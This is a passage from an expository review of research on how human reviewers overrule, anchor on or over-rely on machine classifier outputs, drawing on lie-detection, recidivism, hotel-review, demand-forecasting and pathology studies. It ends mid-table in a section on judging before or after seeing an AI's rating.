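The rates also show that nearly all of the 51 flips with the capped slider changed "lie" to "truthful", as did about four in five of the 165 flips with the free slider. Raising the machine's threshold from 50 to about 55 would have changed a similar number of labels to "truthful" as the 202 paid reviewers did with the capped slider.

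Some of the capped slider's shift came from a difference in thresholds rather than from the judges' adjustments. The threshold for calling a statement a lie was 50 for the machine and 52 for the judges, so a statement with a score of 51 would have changed from a lie to truthful even if the judge had left the slider where it started. Twenty-seven statements had scores between 48 and 52, so perhaps 13 or 14 would have changed label in this way. The capped condition produced about 48 fewer "lie" labels than the machine alone, and the difference in thresholds could account for more than a quarter of these.

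Another estimate of the scoring rule's share of the shift is higher, at more than half. Judges lowered the scores by 1.6 points on average, while the higher threshold had the same effect as lowering every score by 2 points. The rule probably had little effect on accuracy, because the machine was right only half the time on scores so close to 50. With the free slider, judges moved scores by 16 points on average, so 2 points matter much less. Scoring all the ratings again with a threshold of 50 would settle how much of the shift came from the rule.

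### The same judges at an airport

Kleinberg and Verschuere designed the task with airport and border screening in mind, where liars are rare. If the error rates from the experiment carried over to 1,000 passengers, of whom 50 were lying, the results would look like this:

| | Liars flagged | Truthful passengers flagged | Accuracy | Share of flagged passengers who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
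| Machine alone | 38 | 380 | 61% | 9% |
| Free slider | about 12 | 228 | 73% | 5% |
| Capped slider | 30 | 247 | 73% | 11% |

Free overruling now improves accuracy by a large amount, but only because it flags fewer people. A passenger flagged under free overruling is no more likely to be lying than one picked at random. The capped slider reaches the same accuracy and catches more than twice as many liars.

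### Scores near the threshold

The strongest argument for human review is that people can decide the cases in which the classifier's output is uncertain. Kleinberg and Verschuere checked this by looking only at statements with scores close to 50.

| Machine's score | Statements | Machine alone | Unaided judges | Free slider | Capped slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 27 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
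| 45 to 55 | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

The only encouraging result is the 60% for the free slider on the closest calls, which comes from at most 27 statements and has a 95% interval of 39% to 79%. In the two wider ranges, the machine was more accurate than the judges in every condition.

Judges reduced accuracy most where the machine was more certain. When its output fell outside the range from 40 to 60, the machine was right about 77% of the time. The published figures imply that judges with the free slider were right on only about 40% of those statements. Free overruling caused a net loss of 63 correct labels, about 50 of them on these statements.

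An organisation could have avoided that part of the loss by sending judges only the statements that scored between 40 and 60. If the judges had assessed these as they did in the experiment, overall accuracy would have been about 65%, much better than when they could overrule everything but still below the machine alone.

### What the design leaves open

The judges could barely tell lies from truths in this task. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by giving authority to reviewers who have nothing to add, and cannot show how skilled reviewers would have used the same sliders. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people's *f* / *b* was about 2.5, which would have been just enough to improve on this classifier.

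The judges also had no private information, because every writer described a different personal plan and a stranger cannot know whether a family usually swims on Saturdays. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that readers would notice implausible details, like the tube from Stansted. They acknowledge that the judges lacked private information and suggest repeating the test in a setting that all the judges know.

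The judges also weren't told what to look for. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people reached accuracies between 59% and 79% by relying only on how detailed a story was. It is unclear whether that rule would have helped here. Truthful plans in this collection contained more concrete detail about times and places, but the lies were longer, averaging 54 words against 47. In two earlier experiments on weekend plans, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, found that liars mentioned more people and places than truthful writers.

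Judges read only the first of each writer's two answers. Kleinberg and Verschuere say that the judges and the classifier rated the same texts, so this probably gave neither an advantage. But writers tried to prove their honesty in the second answer, and a careful reader might have found something to doubt there.

Judges in the earlier experiment were not told how accurate the machine was, and telling them might have made them trust it more. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) name this as a limitation. When they told their own participants that a classifier was 89% accurate, reviewed judgements were still worse than the classifier's. They are wrong, however, to say that both overruling and adjusting within limits brought accuracy back to chance in the earlier experiment, since this happened only with the free slider.

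Averaging makes the results hard to apply to a reviewer who works alone. Suppose a statement starts at 58 and three judges using the capped slider rate it 48, 58 and 60. The average is 55, so the label remains "lie", although the first judge alone would have flipped it. Individual judges may therefore have flipped more labels than the capped results suggest. With the free slider, one judge's extreme rating can outweigh the other two. Ratings of 0, 70 and 70 average 47, which counts as "truthful" even though two of the three judges thought the statement was a lie. Some of the apparent readiness to believe could therefore come from a minority of judges who believed strongly rather than from a majority.

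Some of the true labels may also be wrong, because the experimenters assigned people to lie or tell the truth and could not check whether each writer complied. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) includes these statements in a collection of 41 public datasets, and more than half of the collection has labels that nobody can verify for individual statements. Mislabelled statements would make both the machine and the judges look less accurate than they were.

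The size of the loss also depends on how accurate the machine is, and this one had the advantage of training on 1,313 statements of the same kind it was tested on. When Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained language models on these statements about plans, accuracy reached about 72%, but models trained only on opinions and memories scored about 55% on the plans. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues saw a similar drop for weekend plans, from more than 80% to 63%, when they moved to a new sample of writers. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) gave the statements to 2024 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that with instructions but no training on the task, the models did little better than guessing.

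If a machine were 55% accurate, judges who flipped 53% of its labels at random would lower its accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with the 20 points lost in the experiment. The break-even ratio would be about 1.2 instead of 2.2. If judges with the capped slider had kept their ratio of 1.8 with this machine, their review would have raised accuracy instead of slightly lowering it, as it did in the experiment.

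## Why reviewers overrule correct outputs

The judges in the slider experiment could have earned more by leaving every score alone, yet those with the free slider reversed about half of the machine's correct labels. Researchers have offered five explanations for this: a bias towards one of the two answers, overconfidence in one's own skill, a loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, concern for one's reputation, and experience that covers only some of the cases. Several of these can affect the same person, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

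### A bias towards one answer

According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction, a hidden motive or a warning from a third party. The assumption is usually correct, because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

People may also keep quiet because a false accusation stigmatises the accused and the accuser has to answer for it. In signal detection terms, both this explanation and truth-default theory predict a higher criterion for saying "lie". But truth-default theory is about what people believe, while the consequences of a false accusation affect what they are willing to say.

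People are very reluctant to accuse others of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 510 people each judged one statement about someone's weekend plans. Only 19% of them said "lie", although they knew that half of the statements in the collection were lies and could earn 50 pence for a correct answer. An accusation put the statement writer's £2 bonus at risk.

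Another 510 people saw the verdict of a classifier that was right 67% of the time. They agreed with 87% of its "truthful" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts, and they were right 56% of the time.

A third group could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and 31% did. These buyers agreed with 94% of the "truthful" verdicts and 85% of the "lie" verdicts. In a fourth group, the experimenters took requests for the verdict but withheld it. Those who asked said "lie" 28% of the time, against 21% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. So the buyers do not seem to have been people who simply liked accusing others.

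Von Schenk and colleagues infer that people who would not have asked for a verdict ignore it when they get one. Their figures fit this well. If 31% of people respond to verdicts as the buyers did, and the rest say "lie" 19% of the time whatever the verdict, then about 40% of "lie" verdicts and 15% of "truthful" verdicts would lead to an accusation. The observed figures were 40% and 13%. People may therefore not have found "truthful" verdicts more convincing, even though they agreed with them more often, since most were going to say "truthful" anyway. The weak response to "lie" verdicts is hard to explain with truth-default theory, under which a warning from a third party should arouse more suspicion.

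Loconte and colleagues tested whether people trust a lie detector more when it is more accurate and more confident. Their 373 participants each read ten accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, with a note on why the writer might have lied, for instance to get more money from an insurer. The experimenters knew which accounts were deceptive and made up the lie detector's verdicts so that either 54% or 89% were right. Participants knew which accuracy applied to them.

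Each verdict appeared as a position on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants answered on a second slider that started at 0. The experimenters randomly assigned each verdict one of five confidence levels, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The table shows how far participants' answers were from the verdicts on average, with positive numbers for departures towards "truthful".

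| Verdict's distance from 0 | "Lie", 89% machine | "Truthful", 89% machine | "Lie", 54% machine | "Truthful", 54% machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | +8 | +8 | +6 | +6 |
| 10 to 19 | +12 | +5 | +16 | 0 |
| 20 to 29 | +15 | −4 | +21 | −10 |
| 30 to 39 | +25 | −8 | +27 | −12 |
| 40 to 50 | +26 | −15 | +40 | −23 |

Contrary to what they expected, Loconte and colleagues found that people departed further from the accurate machine's verdicts when these were confident, especially when they were accusations.

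Part of this effect is mechanical, because answers can be further from an extreme verdict. A participant who ignored the machine and left the slider at 0 would be 5 points from a verdict of −5 and 45 points from a verdict of −45. Confident "lie" verdicts were actually more persuasive than hesitant ones. With the 89% machine, participants' answers averaged about +3 after the most hesitant "lie" verdicts and about −19 after the most confident.

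The extra room does not explain why people treated accusations and acquittals differently, because a verdict of +45 leaves as much room as one of −45. Participants departed from the 89% machine's most confident "lie" verdicts by 26 points and from its most confident "truthful" verdicts by only 15. Half of that difference, just under 6 points, is how far they leaned towards believing the writer. After the most hesitant verdicts of either kind, the lean was about 8 points. It was between 5 and 9 points at every level of confidence, for both machines, so people favoured the writer no more strongly against a confident accusation than against a hesitant one.

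A lean of this size can flip only verdicts near 0. After the 89% machine's most confident "lie" verdicts, half of the answers were no more than 20 points closer to "truthful", so they stayed well on the "lie" side.

With the 89% machine, participants' answers had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the machine alone. As the example of the trusting reviewer showed, a uniform lean toward one answer does not change AUC, so the loss must come from participants disagreeing with the machine about particular accounts and from differences in how far each participant leaned. With the 54% machine, participants' AUC was 0.57 and the machine's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

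The experiment may understate the consequences of accusing a writer, since participants earned the same £1.80 whatever they answered and saw no sign that a writer would suffer. Loconte and colleagues found that the effect of confidence on accusations and acquittals depended on the machine's accuracy, but this result disappeared when they added back the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

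The reluctance to accuse may be specific to judging lies. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people whether each of 50 defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. They answered, saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time, and could then change their answer. Their first answers predicted a new crime in 48% of cases, which matched the true rate, while the program predicted one in only 32%.

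In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who disagreed with a program accepted its advice at least as readily when it predicted a new crime as when it predicted none. In 1,149 cases, the participant at first expected a new crime and the program did not, and the advice reduced the number of these disagreements by 18%. In the 309 cases where the program expected a new crime and the participant did not, the reduction was 26%. The researchers report that advice predicting no new crime had the stronger effect, in line with the presumption of innocence, but this advice also met far more initial disagreement.

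### Overestimating one's own skill

People who expect to do better than the machine have a reason to overrule it. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions. They answered each question, saw an AI's answer and then answered again. The AI was right on four questions out of six. After six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

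People who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimate was exact. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, overestimators switched 27% of the time, compared with 58% for people with exact estimates. Overestimators' final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for people with exact estimates and 67% for the AI alone.

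The design probably exaggerates the effect of overconfidence, because the same six answers determine both who counts as an overestimator and how often that person accepted advice. For example, two people might both think they got four right. If one switched to the AI's answers and scored four, while the other rejected them and scored two, only the second would count as an overestimator.

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's opinions of themselves with a short tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Overestimators' accuracy then rose from 46% to 51%, which could be due to chance, while underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest the tutorial may have made underestimators feel superior to the AI. But people with unusually high or low scores on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six, with or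 without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on final accuracy.

In the experiment with the fictitious lie detector, participants who thought they were better than the machine tended to depart further from its verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.34. Even those who knew the machine was right 89% of the time rated themselves slightly above it on average. Participants gave these ratings after the task, though, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Loconte and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people overestimating how well humans in general detect lies.

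People can also follow a machine too little without overrating themselves. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Most versions of the task gave them some help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time, but even in the version that helped most, participants were right only 75% of the time. Only 18% of participants overestimated their own score, while about 42% estimated it correctly and 40% underestimated it.

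How people rank themselves against the classifier may matter more than how accurate they think it is. In the experiment on weekend plans, people were modestly more likely to ask for the classifier's verdict when they believed more strongly that it was better than they were. An increase of one standard deviation in that belief raised the chance of a request by about 5 percentage points. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy did not predict whether they asked.

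### Losing confidence after seeing an error

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced much of it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

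People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, while those of people who saw both its results and their own were off by about 27. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 among people who had seen its results and 3.1 among those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

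The same thing happened when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who were shown both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. These participants were still among the least likely to choose it. Participants who chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts reacted similarly, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

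These participants made one choice for all the forecasts to come, whereas a reviewer can accept one output and reject the next. Evidence from case-by-case review suggests that seeing early errors does not make people follow a program less often. In a second study of defendants, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. Participants who at first saw mostly wrong advice went on to follow the program as often as those who at first saw mostly correct advice. But each version had only 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

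### Protecting one's reputation

Unlike the participants in these experiments, employees have jobs to protect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows mathematically why this might lead them to overrule an algorithm they know is better than they are.

In his model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Half of all workers are skilled and predict better than the algorithm, and half are unskilled and predict worse. Workers know their own type, but the manager sees only the worker's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the outcome. The worker wants the manager to believe that they are skilled.

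The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and unskilled workers copied the algorithm, but Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers ever overruled the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the worker's prediction turned out to be wrong. Every unskilled worker would then want to overrule it too. In the stable outcome, unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm sometimes copy it and sometimes overrule it, in proportions that make both choices equally good for their reputation.

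Let *v* be the accuracy of skilled workers, *u* that of unskilled workers and *a* that of the algorithm. If unskilled workers copy the algorithm in a share *g* of their disagreements with it, then

combined accuracy = ½*v* + ½[*ga* + (1 − *g*)*u*].

In Weitzner's example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. At these accuracies, unskilled workers copy the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. Combined accuracy is 58.5%, lower than the algorithm's and almost the same as if the workers had no algorithm. Ideal use of the algorithm would raise combined accuracy to 61%.

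Unskilled workers copy the algorithm more often when it is much more accurate than they are. If skilled workers are 90% accurate, the algorithm 80% and unskilled workers 60%, then by the same equations unskilled workers copy the algorithm in about 45% of disagreements. Combined accuracy is then about 79.5%, just below the algorithm's 80% and well below the ideal 85%.

Weitzner does not test the model on data, but he cites research in which patients rated doctors who used a computer's recommendations lower than doctors who did not. The model's result depends on the manager seeing the algorithm's prediction. If only the worker saw it, nobody could tell an override from an ordinary prediction. Weitzner doubts that a firm could keep the output hidden, because the staff who maintain the algorithm will want to see it. Comparing reviewers with the machine also requires stored outputs, which would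 make every override visible.

### Learning from only some of the cases

Reviewers may also overrule too often because they rarely find out when an override was wrong. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan have modelled this problem. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* illustrates it with a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. A biopsy would show whether the machine was right, but if the doctor decides against one, there is no result and the doctor's trust in the machine stays the same.

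Suppose a machine recommends 100 biopsies, and 60 of the patients have cancer. A sceptical doctor performs only 50 of the biopsies and finds 30 cancers and 20 false alarms. The doctor does not see the 30 cancers among the other patients, at least not at the time, and so does not learn that the machine was right about them. A doctor can therefore go on overruling too often without any dislike of machines.

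This suggests that organisations should follow up the cases in which reviewers overruled the machine, though even complete feedback may not be enough. In the second study of defendants, participants learned the outcome of every case, including those in which they had rejected the advice, but they followed the program no more often than people who had no feedback. They may have had too little to learn from. In the first study, which used the same 50 cases, participants initially disagreed with the program on only about 14, and the program was only moderately more accurate than they were.

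### Stated accuracy, explanations and pay

Lai and Tan gave different groups of 80 people different kinds of help with the hotel reviews. Each person judged 20 reviews.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label, with the words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted | 72.5% |
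| The label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Stating the classifier's accuracy raised people's own accuracy by almost 13 points. But people responded more to seeing a number than to its size. When Lai and Tan falsely stated an accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin, people still followed the labels more than when they saw no accuracy figure. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

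In Lai and Tan's experiment, people followed 78.7% of the labels when the words that influenced the classifier's output were highlighted. They followed 73.4% when random words were highlighted, which was still more than with the label alone. Some of the increase therefore came from seeing highlighted words, regardless of which words they were. In the logic-question experiment, highlighting the passages that most influenced the AI's answer had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted its advice.

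Three of the studies report enough data to calculate fix and break rates. Here, a final answer that differs from the machine's counts as an override, even if the person reached it before seeing the machine's answer.

| | Machine alone | After review | Wrong labels fixed | Correct labels broken | *f* / *b* | *f* / *b* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, label with highlighted words | 87% | 72.5% | 26% | 21% | 1.3 | 6.7 |
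| Von Schenk and colleagues, verdict shown to everyone | 67% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice with stated accuracy | 68% | 62% | 25% | 21% | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The first group had explanations, the second could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the third knew how accurate the machine was. In all three, people were only slightly more likely to overrule a wrong label than a correct one. The hotel-review results suggest that showing people explanations or telling them the machine's accuracy mainly makes them overrule less often. That raises accuracy when the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer, but it does not help the reviewer find the machine's mistakes.

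Paying for accuracy did not help either. In a third study of defendants, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct predictions and others for avoiding one kind of error, but neither payment made people more responsive to the program's advice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people avoided the model even though choosing it would have earned them more on average, and they did so under three different payment rules. A bonus for accuracy gives people no reason to accept advice they believe is wrong. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did get people to follow the program more often by paying them to agree with it, but an organisation that wants agreement can accept the program's outputs without a review.

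## Anchoring on the score and over-reliance on it

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and follow wrong outputs. Some accept a wrong output entirely, which is over-reliance. Others shift their judgement only part of the way towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. This shift may or may not change the label the case ends up with.

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a number unrelated to the question. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* The answers differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers.

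A classifier's score usually does carry information about the case. Moving towards it can therefore improve a judgement as well as spoil it.

### How far a score pulls a judgement

The simplest model treats the final judgement as an average of the machine's score and the reviewer's own estimate:

final = *w* × machine + (1 − *w*) × own.

Here *w* is the weight on advice. It is 0 if the reviewer ignores the machine and 1 if the reviewer adopts its score. Researchers who know all three numbers can work it out from

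*w* = (final − own) / (machine − own).

Suppose a reviewer, judging alone, puts the chance that a statement is a lie at 35%. The machine's score is 75, and the reviewer gives it a weight of 0.5, so the final score is 55. This is above the threshold of 50, so the label is "lie". Relying on the machine's score has corrected the reviewer's mistake if the writer lied, but caused a mistake if the writer told the truth.

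With a weight of 0.3, the same reviewer finishes at 47 and keeps the label "truthful". The score has still moved the estimate by 12 points, but nobody who looked only at labels would notice. The label changes once the weight passes

(threshold − own) / (machine − own),

which is 15 / 40, or about 0.38. So a reviewer can end up with the machine's wrong label after moving much less than halfway towards its score. A reviewer who started at 45 would need a weight of only 0.17, which means that even weak anchoring can decide a close call.

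*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, summarises earlier research on how far people typically move towards advice. On average, people move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. The figure was about 45% in a 2019 study of advice from algorithms, and about 54% among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help.

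To measure the weight, we need the reviewer's own estimate from before they saw the machine's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the machine's does not show that the person relied on it. If the machine's score is 60, a person who moves from 20 to 58 has a weight of 0.95, while someone who moves from 57 to 58 has a weight of 0.33. The judges in the slider experiment gave no estimate before they saw the score, so their individual weights are unknown, though the average with the free slider was probably close to 0.

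The formula also divides by zero if the reviewer and the machine start with the same number, and it gives a negative weight if the reviewer moves away from the machine's estimate. Many researchers replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit. Rosbach and colleagues instead divide the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the person's final answer and the machine's estimate. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. Someone who starts at 40, sees a score of 60 and moves to 30 has a weight on advice of −0.5 by the usual formula and a reliance of 0.25 by the alternative.

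### When following the score is reasonable

How much weight a score deserves depends on how accurate it is. If neither the reviewer nor the machine leans consistently in one direction, and their errors are independent, the most accurate average uses

best *w* = own error² / (own error² + machine error²),

where the errors are standard deviations. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the reviewer's typical error is 20 points and the machine's is 10, it is 0.8.

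| Weight on advice | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (reviewer alone) | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 14.3 points |
| 0.5 | 11.2 points |
| 0.8 | 8.9 points |
| 1 (machine alone) | 10 points |

A reviewer who moves 30% of the way towards this machine's score moves too little, and even one who moves halfway does worse than the machine alone. A reviewer who gave the score any weight between 0.6 and 1 would do better than the machine.

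Independence is a strong assumption, because the reviewer and the machine often rely on the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a statement is 70% likely to be a lie because it is vague, and the machine gives it 70% for the same reason. If lies and truths are equally common, two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the probability to about 84%. Here there is only one piece, so the probability should stay at 70%. Treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the value of the machine's advice as depending on what it adds to the person's existing knowledge. The model also allows that people may combine the two badly.

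Collins argues that researchers apply the term "anchoring bias" too broadly, citing two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with help from an AI. The experimenters told them that the AI was right 85% of the time and chose practice cases that matched that figure. The AI was right only 58% of the time in the first experiment's main task, partly because the experimenters had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. Workers who had 25 seconds for each case rejected the reversed predictions more often than workers who had 10, though the effect was barely significant.

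In the second experiment, the workers could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, including hours of study. Where the AI was wrong, workers who didn't see its predictions were more accurate than workers who did. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias. Collins replies that anyone who gives the AI any weight will do worse on the cases it gets wrong. The workers could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI completely, which makes little sense for people who have heard and seen that it is 85% accurate. When there are two labels and a person's evidence is independent of the AI's, the person should overrule it only if that evidence makes them more than 85% sure.

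Workers who saw the AI's predictions did much better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the AI, because the AI was by then no more accurate than the workers.

A reviewer's pull towards the score is a bias if they give the score more weight than its accuracy justifies, or give any weight to an uninformative number like the one on the wheel. Collins thinks reviewers more often give the score too little weight, because the machine is better than the person at most statistical tasks. The lie-detection experiments fit that view. But if a hospital's machine had stopped working without anyone noticing, even a modest weight on its score would be too much.

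### One weight for every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight every time, whether or not they know something that the algorithm doesn't. A reviewer who does this may give the algorithm the right weight on average but still rely on it too much or too little in nearly every case.

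Suppose a shop manager uses an algorithm that predicts sales of 100 units for an ordinary Saturday. The manager slightly misreads the same sales history and expects 120. With a weight of 0.5 on each forecast, the final forecast is 110. The manager should have accepted 100, having no information the algorithm lacked.

The next Saturday, a street festival will bring in another 60 sales, but the algorithm has no data on it. The algorithm again predicts 100, and the manager, with the same misreading, expects 180. The best forecast is 160, but their average is 140, so by averaging the two the manager has now followed the algorithm too closely.

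A little algebra shows why no single weight works. The manager's own forecast is the algorithm's forecast plus the misreading plus the effect of the private information. Putting this into the averaging model gives

final = machine + (1 − *w*) × misreading + (1 − *w*) × private effect.

The best forecast adds the full effect of the private information to the machine's forecast and leaves out the misreading. A larger *w* removes more of the misreading but also more of the private information.

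The same thing can happen in lie detection. A word-counting classifier gives the statement about taking the tube from Stansted a score of 30. A reader who knows that the tube does not go there is 95% sure that the writer is lying. If this reader always gives the classifier's score a weight of 0.7, the final score is 49.5 and the label stays "truthful". That weight might be sensible for most statements, where the reader has only a vague impression, but here it lets the score outweigh a fact that the classifier could not take into account.

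Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested the idea in an online experiment. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. Naive advice weighting raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, the researchers' term for showing people what information the algorithm uses. This reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. Unlike the highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment, the list of inputs lets people see what information the algorithm is missing.

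In a third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging. They steered participants to adjust the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%. For the manager, this would mean starting at 100 and asking only how many extra sales the festival will bring.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask a person how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use, rather than ask for the person's own forecast. The paper proves in a simplified model that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgement contains random error. In the algebra above, the person would report only the private effect, so the misreading would never enter the forecast.

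These remedies depend on people knowing what information the model already uses. That is easy to explain for a sales model with a few inputs, but harder for a language model that processes a whole text, because a reviewer who notices an odd detail can't tell whether the score already reflects it.

### Pathologists and a fallible machine

Most experiments on following advice use members of the public, but Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

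The study used a working AI system and its actual errors. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, because it had been trained on only one of the study's three image collections.

The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, which improved their accuracy on average. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

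| | Average error, unaided | Average error, with AI | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points | 0.48 |

Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more, and their error fell by more than it did without time pressure, though the difference could be due to chance. Relying on the AI may be sensible when there is no time to look properly.

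The results are worse when the estimates are converted to labels. Laboratories need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved from the opposite side of this threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected the expert's error in 29 of these cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all the estimates, it replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

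An AI's estimate can lead an expert into error even if the expert only partly adopts it. Suppose a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI estimates 34%. With the weights the study found, the pathologist's final estimate would be about 26%, so the sample would pass a test it should fail.

The 7% figure is similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across other medical fields. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The share of judgements that changed from right to wrong must be higher among cases where the expert was initially correct and the AI was wrong.

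However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody repeated the task without it, and an expert who puts a sample at 23% one day may well say 27% two weeks later. This variation also affects the measured pull, because an expert who ignored the AI could still move closer to the truth on a second look, and therefore closer to an AI that was near the truth. But random changes do not easily explain why a weaker pull persisted on images where the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

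Participants abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI output 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues read this as a sign that time pressure makes the errors more severe, but with so few cases and errors that varied so much in size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

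More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Relying on the AI less helps only when it is wrong, so the lower reliance among experienced experts does not show that experience made them better at telling its good estimates from its bad ones.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

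If an early score acts as an anchor, reviewers might do better by committing to their own judgement first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements per case, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI rated it as either low or high, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

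One group saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or change it, then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But many people in the first group abandoned a correct answer once they saw the rating. The table shows what both groups chose after seeing the wrong rating. The "medium" column follows from the published counts.

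| | Correct | Medium | Accepted the wrong rating |
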